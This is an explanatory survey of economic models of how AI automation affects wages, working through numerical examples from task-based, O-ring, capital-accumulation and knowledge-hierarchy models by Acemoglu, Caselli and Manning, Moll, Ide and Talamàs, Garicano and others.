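In some jobs, tasks complement each other more strongly. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

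Suppose a lawyer has three tasks on a case, and the quality of each is the fraction of the day spent on it. A perfect job is worth $1,000. If the lawyer spends a third of the day on each task, the job is worth 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 of that, or about $37. A software tool can do any one of the tasks at 80 percent quality. With one tool, the lawyer has half a day for each of the other two tasks, and the job is worth $200. With two tools, the lawyer has the whole day for the last task, and the job is worth $640.

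If each tool costs $250, buying one loses money because it adds only $163. Buying two adds $603 for $500, so the firm buys both or neither. Gans and Goldfarb find such jumps in adoption even when the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of tasks in a workflow. Automating one step is worth more if an AI system can also do the steps next to it, so much of the benefit arrives only once the AI can handle a long run of steps. In both models, a long period with little automation is weak evidence that automation will stay limited.

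The lawyer is now worth up to $140 to the firm after the cost of the tools, compared with $37 before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labor income, and that indexes of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

The gain may disappear with further progress. Suppose tools fall to $100 each. The firm can now make $212 on the case with three tools and no lawyer, or $440 before the lawyer's pay with two tools and a lawyer, so it would pay the lawyer up to $228. If the tools then improve to 95 percent quality, the firm can make $557 without the lawyer or $702 before pay with one, and the most it would pay drops to $145. Gans warns in the plain-language essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible threat.

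That essay responds to a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans replies that this depends on demand. Cheaper and better legal work might bring in enough new clients to keep every lawyer busy, or the profession might need fewer lawyers. And if workers are interchangeable, a lawyer who becomes more valuable to the firm won't necessarily earn more, just as the plumber at the burst main earned no more than the others. For O-ring effects to raise wages in general, they have to make the least valuable work more valuable too, or create so many good jobs that nobody needs to do it.

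When skill is scarce, workers in a job can keep the gain from automation. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models firms that can redesign jobs after automation and finds that wage changes depend on the most expert task in a job, as long as the market price of expertise stays the same. For example, a hospital that automates image reading might combine consulting and supervising the AI in one job, or give each task to a different specialist. A radiologist's pay would then depend partly on how the hospital divides these tasks.

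### New tasks for people

The boundary can also shift in labor's favor when people invent work that machines can't do. Acemoglu and colleagues give radiology, management consulting and driving for ride-hailing apps as examples of new occupations that each depended on a new technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the result a reinstatement effect, the opposite of displacement, and find that it always raises both demand for labor and labor's share of income.

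In the earlier example with one unit of machines, automation cut the wage from 1.18 to 1.00. New tasks that only people can do could then replace some of the automated ones, so that labor again does 60 percent of all tasks. Firms will reorganize production this way only if it raises output above its current level of 2.00. Labor would then earn 60 percent of more than 2.00, so the wage would be above 1.20, higher than before automation began.

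New tasks raise both output and labor's share, so the two effects don't push wages in opposite directions, as they do with automation. Augmentation gives buyers more of the same service, which lowers its price. New tasks avoid this problem by spreading people over more kinds of work.

The result is so favorable partly because the model counts as new tasks only those that people do more cheaply than machines and that firms want to adopt. The model can therefore show how new tasks affect wages, but predicting how many will appear requires a further theory. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo make the division of research between automating old tasks and creating new ones depend on economic conditions. Labor's share of income holds steady only if the two advance together. In their 2019 paper, they infer that over the previous three decades in the United States, automation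 had displaced workers faster while the reinstatement of labor through new tasks had weakened.

### When workers differ

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to many groups of workers, each better at some tasks than others. In their first case, no group can do another's work. For example, a group might earn a fifth of all pay and lose a twentieth of its tasks to machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers. If there were no machines before and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, their formulas imply that the group's wage falls by about 8 percent, everyone else's rises by about 2 percent, and the average barely changes. The others gain because the displaced workers crowd into their group's remaining tasks, which makes those tasks cheaper.

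Augmentation can hurt the workers it is meant to help in much the same way. If a group earning 5 percent of all pay becomes 10 percent more productive, its wage falls by about 9 percent and everyone else's rises by 1 percent. Buyers want only a little more of what the group makes, so the price falls by a larger percentage than the group's output rises.

When displaced workers can do other people's work, part of their wage loss spreads to those people, as it did from the plumbers to the painters. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. These effects can reach many groups, but they can't make any other group lose more than the group whose work is in less demand.

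Acemoglu and Loebbing model which workers automation hurts most. They rank tasks by complexity and workers by skill, and assume machines are best at some task in between. Automation can then begin in the middle, because the least skilled people already work so cheaply that replacing them saves little. Displaced workers move to simpler or more complex tasks, and those whose old tasks were closest to the machines' tasks lose most. If machines get cheap enough, and the least skilled workers' advantage over them lies in complex tasks, automation eventually takes over the simplest tasks too, and from then on the lowest-paid workers do worst.

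The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that automatic machines were the economic equivalent of slave labor and that anyone competing with them would have to accept the consequences. Acemoglu and Loebbing also find that this holds for workers whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match the machines'. The real wages of these workers always fall, while people with a different profile may gain.

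In both of these models the average wage always rises, so wages can't all fall. This result depends as much on the models' assumptions as on how they treat tasks. The main assumption is that firms can buy as many machines as they like at a constant price. Acemoglu and Loebbing say that the effects on wages are worse if machines become more expensive as firms use more of them. The constant-price assumption also affects when the harm comes. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, falling machine prices do the most harm early on, when machines do little and the savings from cheaper ones are small. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with a fixed supply of nine units of machines, the harm comes late.

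Their model also treats AI, unlike earlier automation, as a technology that extends machines to tasks they could not do before, without improving them much at what they already did. In the model, AI causes larger wage losses at the bottom and larger gains at the top than a general fall in the cost of machines that adds the same amount to total output. This is because more of AI's progress consists of taking over tasks, and less of the deepening that raises everyone's pay.

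## Why wages need not fall once capital can expand, and when they still can

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) shows that the task model's result, that the average wage rises when machines have a constant price, holds much more generally. The paper assumes constant returns to scale, a constant interest rate, and competitive markets, so prices equal costs and wages equal marginal products. The technology can do anything, including replace people, as long as it makes something cheaper to produce and nothing more expensive.

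Under these assumptions, the real wage of at least one type of worker must rise. The average real wage also rises if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain, because relative wages then stay fixed and all wages move together. Caselli and Manning think free movement is not a bad approximation, since employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time while relative wages have changed only modestly.

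At least one worker must gain. If none did, the price of at least one good would have risen faster than every wage. The good whose price rose fastest would then have risen faster than the wages of the workers who make it. The prices of its materials would have risen no faster than its own price. Neither would the rent on the machines that make it, because a machine's rent moves in line with the machine's price when the interest rate is constant. The new technology would have added nothing to the good's cost. That cost would therefore have risen more slowly than the good's price, which competition doesn't allow.

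This rules out a fall in all wages, but only if the assumptions hold. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) call such a fall unlikely rather than impossible.

### Why the gain goes to labor

The proof is shortest for an economy with one kind of worker and one good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. With constant returns and competition, the payments to all inputs add up to exactly the value of output. Total wages are therefore whatever remains after firms have paid for materials and machines:

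wL = F(L, X, K, θ) − X − (r + δ)K

Here w is the wage, L the number of workers, X materials, K machines, θ the state of technology, F output, r the interest rate, and δ the fraction of machines that wears out each year.

Now suppose technology improves a little, directly raising output by an amount G. Firms may also change how many machines they use, but the last machine they rent adds r + δ to output and costs r + δ, so this doesn't change what remains after paying for machines and materials. That is true whether the machines replace people or help them, and the same reasoning applies to materials. Total wages therefore rise by the full amount G, because labor is the only input that can't expand.

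In Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), Gans traces this result to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who was also an economist. Simon had been wondering why machines ruined horses but not people. He wrote the cost of a unit of output as

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

where a is the labor and b the capital that go into one unit, and the capital lasts for one period. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10 percent. The wage is then 0.90. An automated method needs only 0.3 units of labor but 0.6 units of capital. At the old wage it costs 0.93, so firms adopt it, and competition for workers pushes the wage up to 1.13.

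The same workforce now produces two-thirds more and uses twice as much capital. If savers would provide that much capital only at an interest rate above about 22 percent, the wage would end up below 0.90. Simon identified this as the only way better technology could lower real wages. The economist Benjamin Moll wrote in a comment under Gans's post that he and two colleagues were working on a model of that exception.

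### How workers and machine owners divide the gain

That model appears in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), *Uneven Growth*. It uses an identity that holds for small changes in any competitive economy with constant returns:

productivity gain = labor's share × rise in the wage + capital's share × rise in the rental rate

All three changes are percentages. If the rental rate doesn't change, the whole gain must go to wages, but if it rises enough, wages must fall.

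In the Cobb-Douglas economy from the task model, the same automation can lower the wage while the stock of machines is fixed and raise it once the stock grows. With four units of machines, raising their share of tasks from 40 to 50 percent increased output by 17 percent but cut the wage from 2.05 to 2.00. The gain went to machine owners, because the rental rate rose from 0.34 to 0.50. If investors then build machines until the rental rate returns to 0.34, the stock grows from 4 to about 8.6 units and the wage rises to 2.93.

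| Machines at first | Wage before | Wage after, same machines | Machines that restore the old wage | Machines once the rental rate is back | Wage then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 2.93 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 3.00 | no extra needed | 22.7 | 4.77 |

Wages can recover long before the rental rate does. In the middle row, 5 percent more machines are enough to restore the old wage, though the full gain takes more than twice as many. Where machines are scarce, as in the top row, the stock has to grow by nearly 40 percent just to restore the old wage, and the eventual wage gain is only 8 percent.

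Growth on this scale takes time. If a machine rents for 11.5 percent of its price each year, roughly what Moll and colleagues assume, the extra 4.6 units in the middle row cost about four years of the economy's original output. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting, so their results don't rule out a fall in wages during the adjustment.

Autor and Kausik find a peak in wages because they hold capital per worker fixed, and elastic capital removes that peak too. With the rental rate at 0.34, the wage would be 12.3 when machines do 70 percent of tasks. But the economy would then need 84 units of machines, 21 times the original stock. The further automation goes, the more capital savers must provide at an unchanged return for the optimistic result to hold.

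### Why the interest rate might rise

Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why new machines should raise the long-run interest rate. In most standard models, that rate depends on how fast the economy grows and how impatient people are, and a new machine has no obvious effect on impatience. If a higher return leads people to save more, they keep saving until the return falls to its original level.

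Moll and colleagues reach a different answer by assuming that fortunes don't last. People die without passing on their wealth, heirs spend it, and businesses fail. Someone then has to build that wealth again out of wages. When automation makes capital more important relative to labor, households have to build larger fortunes from a smaller share of income, and they do so only for a higher return. In the simplest version of the model, in which machines never wear out, the long-run return is

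r = ρ + pσα

where ρ measures impatience, p is the yearly chance that a household loses its wealth, σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α, so it raises r permanently. If p is zero, the return goes back to ρ and the average wage rises. Above some value of p, the average wage falls for good.

Small changes in the return to capital have large effects. Moll and colleagues give an example in which automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent, capital's share is 34.5 percent, and the rental rate rises by 10 percent, from 11.5 to about 12.5 percent a year. The higher rent takes 3.45 points, more than the entire 2.5-point gain, so by the identity the average wage falls by about 1.5 percent. In their simulation of American automation since 1980, output grows by 11 percent, but the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 and 1 percent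 lower in the long run. The wage falls even though capital responds strongly, growing by about half when the return rises by one percentage point.

Trends in returns are the main evidence that could decide between the two views. Interest rates on government bonds fell for decades, which seems to favor Caselli and Manning. Moll and colleagues reply that the relevant return is what investors earn on all their wealth, which they estimate has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. That rise is consistent with their model, although other things besides automation could have caused it. Their simulated wage loss also depends on the productivity gain being modest. If automation had raised productivity by 5 percent in the example above, the average wage would have risen by more than 2 percent despite the higher rent.

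### When more machines lead to more automation

Adding capital can't lower the wage if technology stays the same and there are constant returns and competition, as Acemoglu (2025) proves at the start of *Capital and Wages*. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, 10 percent more AI capital raises the wage by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.4 percent, while the rent on AI capital falls by 4.7 percent.

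Acemoglu then lets technology respond to the supply of machines. When machines are abundant, methods that use many of them become more attractive, so the companies that develop technology put more effort into automation. In one of his example economies, the number of machines per worker rises from 4 to 6. If technology didn't change, the wage would rise by 12 percent. But developers automate more, which raises machines' share of income from 28 to 44 percent, and the wage falls by 10 percent even though output rises by 16 percent.

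This is possible because developers have already pushed automation to the point where a little more of it adds nothing to output and only moves income from workers to machine owners. When machines are abundant, developers find it worthwhile to automate further, and each further step reduces workers' income by more than the extra machines raise it.

The result is consistent with the identity. In Acemoglu's example, the rental rate rises by 23 percent even though there are 50 percent more machines, because automation has created so many new uses for them. So more capital doesn't always bring the rental rate back down, although it did in the Cobb-Douglas economy, where the extent of automation stayed at 50 percent.

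How often this happens is an open question. In the example, adding machines lowers the wage until there are about 7.4 per worker, then raises it. These units don't correspond to anything in real data. The result also requires that one company develops the technology and others use it, or that firms' choices of technology affect one another. If each firm chose its own technology without affecting anyone else, more capital would raise wages. Acemoglu presents the result as a possibility and calls for research on how technology responds to capital.

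He also shows that the effect can be hard to see when wages are rising over a long period. In his growth model, technology that makes workers more productive keeps improving, so wages rise in the long run. A permanent increase in saving still puts wages below the path they would have followed, and they grow more slowly from then on. So even if capital and wages rose together for a century, the extra capital may not have caused all of the rise in wages.

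### Expensive machines, higher markups and lost wage premiums

Even with a constant interest rate, machines can become more expensive if the people who build them are scarce. Caselli and Manning construct an economy in which the average wage falls for this reason. The task model with one unit of machines gives a simple version. Suppose only a fixed group of specialists can build machines, they work by hand, and they build only enough each year to replace the machines that wear out, so the stock can't grow. When the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40 to 50 percent, other workers' wage falls from 1.18 to 1.00, and the price and rent of a machine rise by 28 percent.

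The builders' pay also rises by 28 percent. If half of the rent covers wear and goes to them, their total pay rises from 0.39 to 0.50. The two groups' combined pay falls from 1.57 to 1.50, so the average wage falls even though one type of worker gains, as the theorem requires. If other workers could learn to build machines, the stock would grow and everyone would end up better off.

Caselli and Manning wrote in 2017 that most data showed investment goods getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. The average wage could fall this way only if investment goods as a group became more expensive relative to consumer goods. A shortage of one kind, such as the AI chips whose rents Patel mentioned, would not be enough if other equipment kept getting cheaper.

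If competition weakens, firms can raise their markup, the percentage by which price exceeds cost, and this can stop any workers from gaining. A constant markup doesn't have this effect. In Simon's example, the automated method cost 0.93 at the old wage. If the firms that adopt it can charge 7.5 percent over cost, they keep the entire gain and the wage stays at 0.90; with a larger markup, the wage falls. Caselli and Manning regard this as a problem of market power more than of technology, though a technology that only a few companies control could be both kinds of problem.

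The labor market may not be competitive either. Some workers then earn more than they could elsewhere, and automation can eliminate this premium. Suppose a union contract sets a job's pay at $40 an hour, the worker could earn $30 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $35. Automating saves the firm $5 an hour but takes $10 from the worker. The economy is $5 worse off, since it uses $35 of machine time to replace labor worth $30. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) finds evidence that losses of this kind were sizable in the United States from 1980 to 2016. Such losses can lower average pay even when capital is cheap and plentiful, but once a worker's premium is gone, further automation can't take it away again.

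### Valuable problems as a fixed factor

The ranked list of problems is inconsistent with the assumption of constant returns. The usual defense of that assumption is a thought experiment, which Barnett describes in an article for the research organization Epoch AI. If there were a second Earth with the same people, machines and land, the two together would produce twice as much as one.

The ranked list passes this test if we copy everything. With twice as many workers, twice as many machines and a second copy of the list, output doubles and the wage stays the same. Returns decrease only when the number of solvers grows and the list doesn't, so the problems are a fixed factor, like land.

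What firms have left after paying for materials and machines now goes to both wages and the rent that people collect for access to the problems. The proof still shows that this total rises, but not how it splits between wages and rent. In the example with free machines, the total rises by a quarter while wages halve.

The argument that wages will fall and the theorem that they won't are both valid, but they rest on different assumptions about whether labor is the only important input that can't expand. Caselli and Manning accept that, with decreasing returns, wages can rise or fall. They think labor is the main fixed input today but might not always be. If robots needed a rare mineral, for instance, its owners could take the gains.

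Decreasing returns matter more than the other exceptions for the claim that everyone's wage will fall. When machines are expensive because the workers who build them are scarce, those workers gain. When the gain goes to the owners of a fixed factor, every type of worker can lose, and changing occupations doesn't help. A sharp enough rise in the interest rate or in markups could also lower all wages, but savers would then have a reason to save more, or rival firms to charge less, which would work against the rise. A shortage of a fixed factor can't be corrected this way because nobody can make more of it.

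The size of the fixed factor is therefore crucial. In the ranked list, the owners of problems collect a third of output even before machines arrive. Trammell notes that natural resources earn a fairly small share of income today, and concludes that constant returns are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy doesn't change too much. But worthwhile problems might be scarce without their value being counted as resource income. Some of that value could be in companies' profits, and some could go to customers, as it did when competition made solutions cheap.

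### If machines can do everything

Caselli and Manning's theorem depends on labor being scarce, so it is of little use if machines can do all of a person's work. In their long-run comparison, wages and prices would then both fall to zero, which they describe as total abundance. They say that going further would require a model of the transition.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains why this would be a break with the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, the return on each one falls and the value of labor rises. Accumulating capital has therefore tended to lower interest rates and raise wages. If machines no longer need people to operate them, more machines can be added while still earning a good return, and labor's share of income can shrink toward zero.

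The wage can still rise. Trammell compares several simple economies in which machines can produce everything without people. In the table below, K is the quantity of machines, L is one unit of labor, and the wage is labor's marginal product.

| Output | Wage with K = 1 | Wage with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | 2 | 11 |
| K + L | 1 | 1 |
| √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The top economy has constant returns, and people and machines complement each other slightly. The wage rises from 2 to 11, although labor's share falls from 50 to 9 percent. In the middle economy, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and the wage stays the same because adding a machine doesn't change how much a worker adds to output. Only the bottom economy has decreasing returns. People and machines are perfect substitutes there too, but both use something in fixed supply, so adding machines leaves less of it for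 each worker, as on the ranked list.

Even with constant returns, wages can fall because owners can move capital away from workers. Suppose a machine can either work alone or serve as equipment for people. In one example, a machine working alone produces 0.5 a year, each worker has one unit of equipment, and the wage is 0.5. If machines working alone become twice as productive, owners take away three-quarters of the workers' equipment because it now earns more working alone, and the wage falls to 0.25. The rental rate doubles, so this is another case in which the return on capital doesn't stay constant. Wages would not fall if technology also made equipped workers sufficiently more productive.

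Barnett expects fixed factors to eventually push wages down under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work. At first, he argues, the scarce input might be ordinary infrastructure. The world's computing capacity routinely doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be an enormous project. A rapid increase in AI workers could therefore crowd existing factories and roads. But AI would also help build more of them and speed up invention, so Barnett thinks wages could remain high or rise for many years.

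Barnett's long-run argument is that invention has limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10 to the power of 129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the number of AI workers keeps growing while land and energy remain scarce, just as populations grew while farmland remained scarce before the Industrial Revolution. Back then wages couldn't stay below what people needed to live, because the population would shrink. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so competition from them could push wages below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

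We can use his Cobb-Douglas formula to calculate how much crowding this would take. Suppose land and other fixed resources earn 5 percent of income, and that people, AI workers and ordinary capital all grow by the same factor. If they grew a hundredfold, the wage would fall by about 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would cancel that out. To cut the wage by 90 percent without any technological progress, they would have to grow by a factor of 10^20. If fixed resources earned 30 percent of income instead, hundredfold growth would cut the wage by 75 percent.

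The formula assumes that the fixed resources' share of income never changes. If people and machines can't easily do without land or energy, that share grows as those resources become scarcer, and wages fall faster. Barnett's forecast of a crash within 20 years therefore holds only if some bottleneck is much tighter than land is today or infrastructure lags far behind AI.

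## Models in which people solve the problems machines cannot

On the ranked list, problems differ in value but not in difficulty, and a machine that takes on a problem always solves it. Real machines often get stuck, which leaves people with the problems the machines have failed to solve. That work may be harder than before without being worth any less. Economists study this situation with models of knowledge hierarchies, in which workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to solvers, who know more but have limited time.

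### How a knowledge hierarchy works

The economist Luis Garicano introduced the model in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) added AI to it. Before AI, all the workers and solvers are people. An attempt at a problem takes a day, and each solved problem is worth 1.

Someone who can solve 60 percent of problems produces 0.6 a day alone. Suppose they can ask a solver for help when they get stuck, and each question takes half a day of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Five such workers get stuck on two problems a day between them, which fills the solver's day. If the solver can handle 90 percent of all problems, the team produces 4.5 a day. The five workers would have produced 3 without help, so the solver adds 1.5, compared with the 0.9 the solver would produce alone.

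Extra knowledge is worth more in a solver, who applies it to many workers' problems, than in a worker, where it mainly saves the solver's time. It therefore makes sense to keep the people who know most away from routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

The model applies to tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't write down as rules. Nobody can tell in advance whether the solver will know the answer, so every question takes time. Ide and Talamàs argue that AI differs from earlier software because it can learn tacit knowledge from examples, and firms can then run as many copies of the AI as their computing power allows.

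### What people earn for helping machines

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) assume that all people are equally skilled, so any change in the wage affects everyone. Each problem in their model has two parts. Resolving a tax dispute, for instance, might depend partly on understanding the client and partly on knowing the case law.

Suppose the difficulty of each part is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two difficulties are independent. Someone with a skill of 0.8 in one part can then solve that part of 80 percent of problems. People have a skill of 0.8 in the first part and 0.3 in the second, and machines have 0.3 and 0.9. Working alone, a person can solve 24 percent of problems (0.8 × 0.3) and a machine 27 percent (0.3 × 0.9).

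There are so many machines that people can't help them all, and some machines work alone. Each of those produces 0.27 a day, so competition sets the rent of every machine at 0.27. When other machines get stuck, they pass the problem to a person, who spends c days on it. Firms compete for people, so the wage equals everything that a person's help adds:

wage = (1/c) × (T − M)/(1 − M)

M is the share of problems a machine solves alone, and T is the share it solves with a person's help. The fraction (T − M)/(1 − M) is the chance that a person can solve a problem the machine cannot, and 1/c is the number of problems a person can look at in a day.

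If a person and a machine can combine partial solutions, the person handles the first part of each problem and the machine handles the second. Together they solve 72 percent of the problems (0.8 × 0.9). The table shows the outcomes for every 100 problems and how they change when the machine improves.

| Machine's skills | Machine solves alone | Machine passes on | Person then solves | Nobody solves | Wage |
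|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 27 | 73 | 45 | 28 | 0.62/c |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 45 | 55 | 27 | 28 | 0.49/c |
| 0.3 and 1.0 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0.71/c |

When the machine's weak skill rises to 0.5, it solves 18 more problems alone. People were already solving all 18 with the machine's help, so the total stays at 72. The 28 hopeless problems still reach people and now make up half of what the machine passes on, up from 38 percent. People waste more of their time, and the wage falls.

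When the machine's strong skill rises to 1.0, it solves three more problems alone, all previously unsolvable. People can also solve five more with the machine's help, because it can now do the second part of each. A problem the machine passes on is therefore more likely to be one that a person can help solve, and the wage rises. Ide and Talamàs compare improving the strong skill to the deepening of automation in task models, and improving the weak skill to machines taking over more tasks.

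So the wage can fall even though each solved problem is worth as much as before. It falls only because people spend more time on problems they can't solve. If machines could identify the problems people can solve, they would pass on only those, and the wage would be 1/c in all three rows. Ide and Talamàs rule this out because the knowledge is tacit, and experts can't say exactly which problems they can solve without trying them. How far wages fall as machines improve therefore depends partly on how well machines and people can judge who can solve which problems.

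### When only complete solutions can be shared

When a person has to start from the beginning instead of building on the machine's partial answer, they help only if they can do both parts of the problem. People can solve 24 of every 100 problems this way, but the machine has already solved 9 of those, so people add 15. The wage is 15/73 divided by c, or 0.21/c, a third of what it was when people and machines could combine their work.

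An improvement in the machine's weak skill now has two opposing effects on the wage. If the skill rises to 0.5, the machine solves 18 more problems. People could have solved 6 of these but not the other 12. Losing the 6 lowers the wage, while no longer having to look at the 12 raises it. In this example, the wage falls overall, to 0.16/c.

But as machines improve, firms can reverse the roles, so that people attempt problems and consult machines. The next table allows for this, with a consultation taking half a day and the machine's strong skill still at 0.9.

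| Machine's weak skill | Wage if partial solutions combine | Wage if only complete solutions count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When only complete solutions count, firms reverse the roles once the machine's weak skill passes about 0.45, and the wage rises from then on. A better machine adviser solves more problems for each person, and its higher rent matters less because one machine can advise several people. When partial solutions combine, the wage keeps falling until the machine is as good as people at the first part. Beyond that point the two columns are the same, because the machine then has all the knowledge that people have.

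This distinction is the main change from the first version of the paper. Ide and Talamàs (2024) found that progress in areas where machines are worse than people lowers labor income, and that if machines start out worse at everything, labor income falls before it rises. In the 2026 version, progress in the machines' weak areas is certain to lower the wage only if partial solutions combine. If they don't, it raises the wage when machines are far enough ahead of people in the machines' strong area.

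The best AI for workers also differs between the two cases. With half-day consultations and partial solutions that combine, the wage is highest, at 1.60, when machines are perfect at the second part and useless at the first. If only complete solutions count, the wage is highest, at 0.62, when machines are perfect at both. AI companies are trying to remove their systems' weak spots. Ide and Talamàs quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing consistency across the board as part of the meaning of AGI.

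Researchers could test which case applies by giving the same problems to people alone, machines alone and the two together. In the example, a team that can share only complete solutions would solve 42 of every 100 problems, and one that can combine partial solutions would solve 72. Ide and Talamàs point out that studies of human–AI teams typically measure the team's performance without separating these two ways of working.

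Every wage in the table is above 0.24, what people earned before machines. In this model, AI can therefore lower pay only relative to an earlier stage of AI. People can always go back to working alone, because there are always more problems to attempt and each is worth the same.

The model also assumes, generously, that even a machine's failed attempts save people time. A person takes a whole day to attempt a problem, but only half a day to review one that a machine has already attempted. As a result, when only complete solutions count, the wage doubles from 0.24 to 0.48 even if the machine has no skill at the first part and so solves nothing. If failed attempts saved no time, that gain would disappear.

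### Who gains when people differ

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, problems again have only one part, but people now differ in how much they know. Ide and Talamàs distinguish autonomous AI, which can attempt problems as well as give advice, from non-autonomous AI, which can only give advice.

The next table applies their formulas to a population in which the share of problems a person can solve is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A consultation again takes half a day. Without AI, the bottom 76 percent of people are workers and the rest are solvers.

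| | No AI | AI solves 42.5%, autonomous | AI solves 42.5%, non-autonomous | AI solves 85%, autonomous | AI solves 85%, non-autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

When autonomous AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems, about as many as an ordinary worker can, the best solvers stop helping people and help AI workers instead, because AI workers are cheap and plentiful. Human workers then have to get help from less knowledgeable solvers. The average wage rises by 10 percent, but about 61 percent of people earn less. Ide and Talamàs mention reports that junior analysts at investment banks have become more distant from senior partners as AI does work the juniors used to do, though they call this evidence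 anecdotal.

When AI can solve 85 percent of problems, it is as capable as a typical solver, and the least knowledgeable people gain from its cheap advice. In this example, they gain whenever AI can solve more than about 71 percent. The losers are now people who can solve roughly 63 to 95 percent of problems, including many former solvers. People exactly as capable as the AI always lose, because a firm can rent AI that does the same work for 0.85 a day. The same AI can also affect countries differently, because one that would count as an ordinary worker in a rich country may count as an expert where people know less.

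Non-autonomous AI is better than autonomous AI for the people who know least. It doesn't compete with them for problems to attempt, and its advice is free because the spare computing power has no other use. It is worse for the people who know most, since it can't do routine work for them and may compete with them as an adviser. Total output is also lower because the spare computing power stands idle. The average wage can still be higher, as in the last column, because all output goes to people and none to the owners of computing power.

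Ide and Talamàs prove that autonomous AI raises total labor income in this model, however good the AI is. Before AI, wages added up to the entire output. If total wages were lower afterward, an investor could rehire everyone in their old jobs, produce the old output and make a profit. Competition would then push wages back up, so wages can't fall for everyone.

The argument holds only if the old firms could still find problems to work on. Ide and Talamàs meet this condition by assuming there are more problems than people and machines together can attempt. If machines had already taken the problems, the investor would have to buy those problems, and recreating the old firms might no longer be profitable.

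### When machines or problems run short

The results also depend on the number of machines per person. In the two-part example, one person can keep up with about 2.7 machines. If there are more than 2.7 machines per person, people's time is scarce and the wage is 1.23. If there are between 0.38 and 2.7, the wage is 0.52, because machines are scarce too and their owners can charge more. If there are fewer than 0.38, some people have no machine to work with, so the wage stays at 0.24 and the owners keep the whole gain. Ide and Talamàs assume the first case because computing power has grown exponentially for two centuries.

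Computing power can also outgrow the supply of problems. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, describes three possible outcomes when people and machines compete for a limited number of problems. The table shows these outcomes for a worker who can solve 20 percent of problems and an expert who can solve 95 percent, when AI can solve 80 percent. It uses the same population and half-day consultations.

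| | Rent on computing power | Price of a problem | Worker's wage | Expert's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 0 | 0.45 | 1.31 |
| More problems than computing power | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| More computing power than problems, autonomous AI | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.50 |
| More computing power than problems, non-autonomous AI | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

When there are more problems than machines can attempt, machine time is valuable because a machine helping a person could be solving problems elsewhere. People are valuable because they save some of that time. Garicano describes computing power in this situation as scarce. Ide and Talamàs call it abundant because they compare it with people's time instead of with the number of problems.

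Once there is more computing power than problems, some of it stands idle and the rent on all of it falls to zero. If the AI is autonomous, the right to work on a problem becomes scarce, and whoever controls the problems collects 0.80 for each. Everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work, because a firm that paid 0.80 for a problem would lose money by giving it to them. People who know more than the AI still earn a wage by solving the problems it can't.

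If the AI isn't autonomous, every problem needs a person. People's time is then the only scarce input, so all income goes to labor. Pay becomes more equal, because free advice from a capable AI makes up for much of the difference in what people know.

Garicano gives radiology as an example of non-autonomous AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI systems were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano reports that demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs in 2025. He attributes this to legal liability and the variety of real cases, which both keep a person involved. The example fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because radiologists need years of training and a license, and a shortage of qualified people would also raise their pay.

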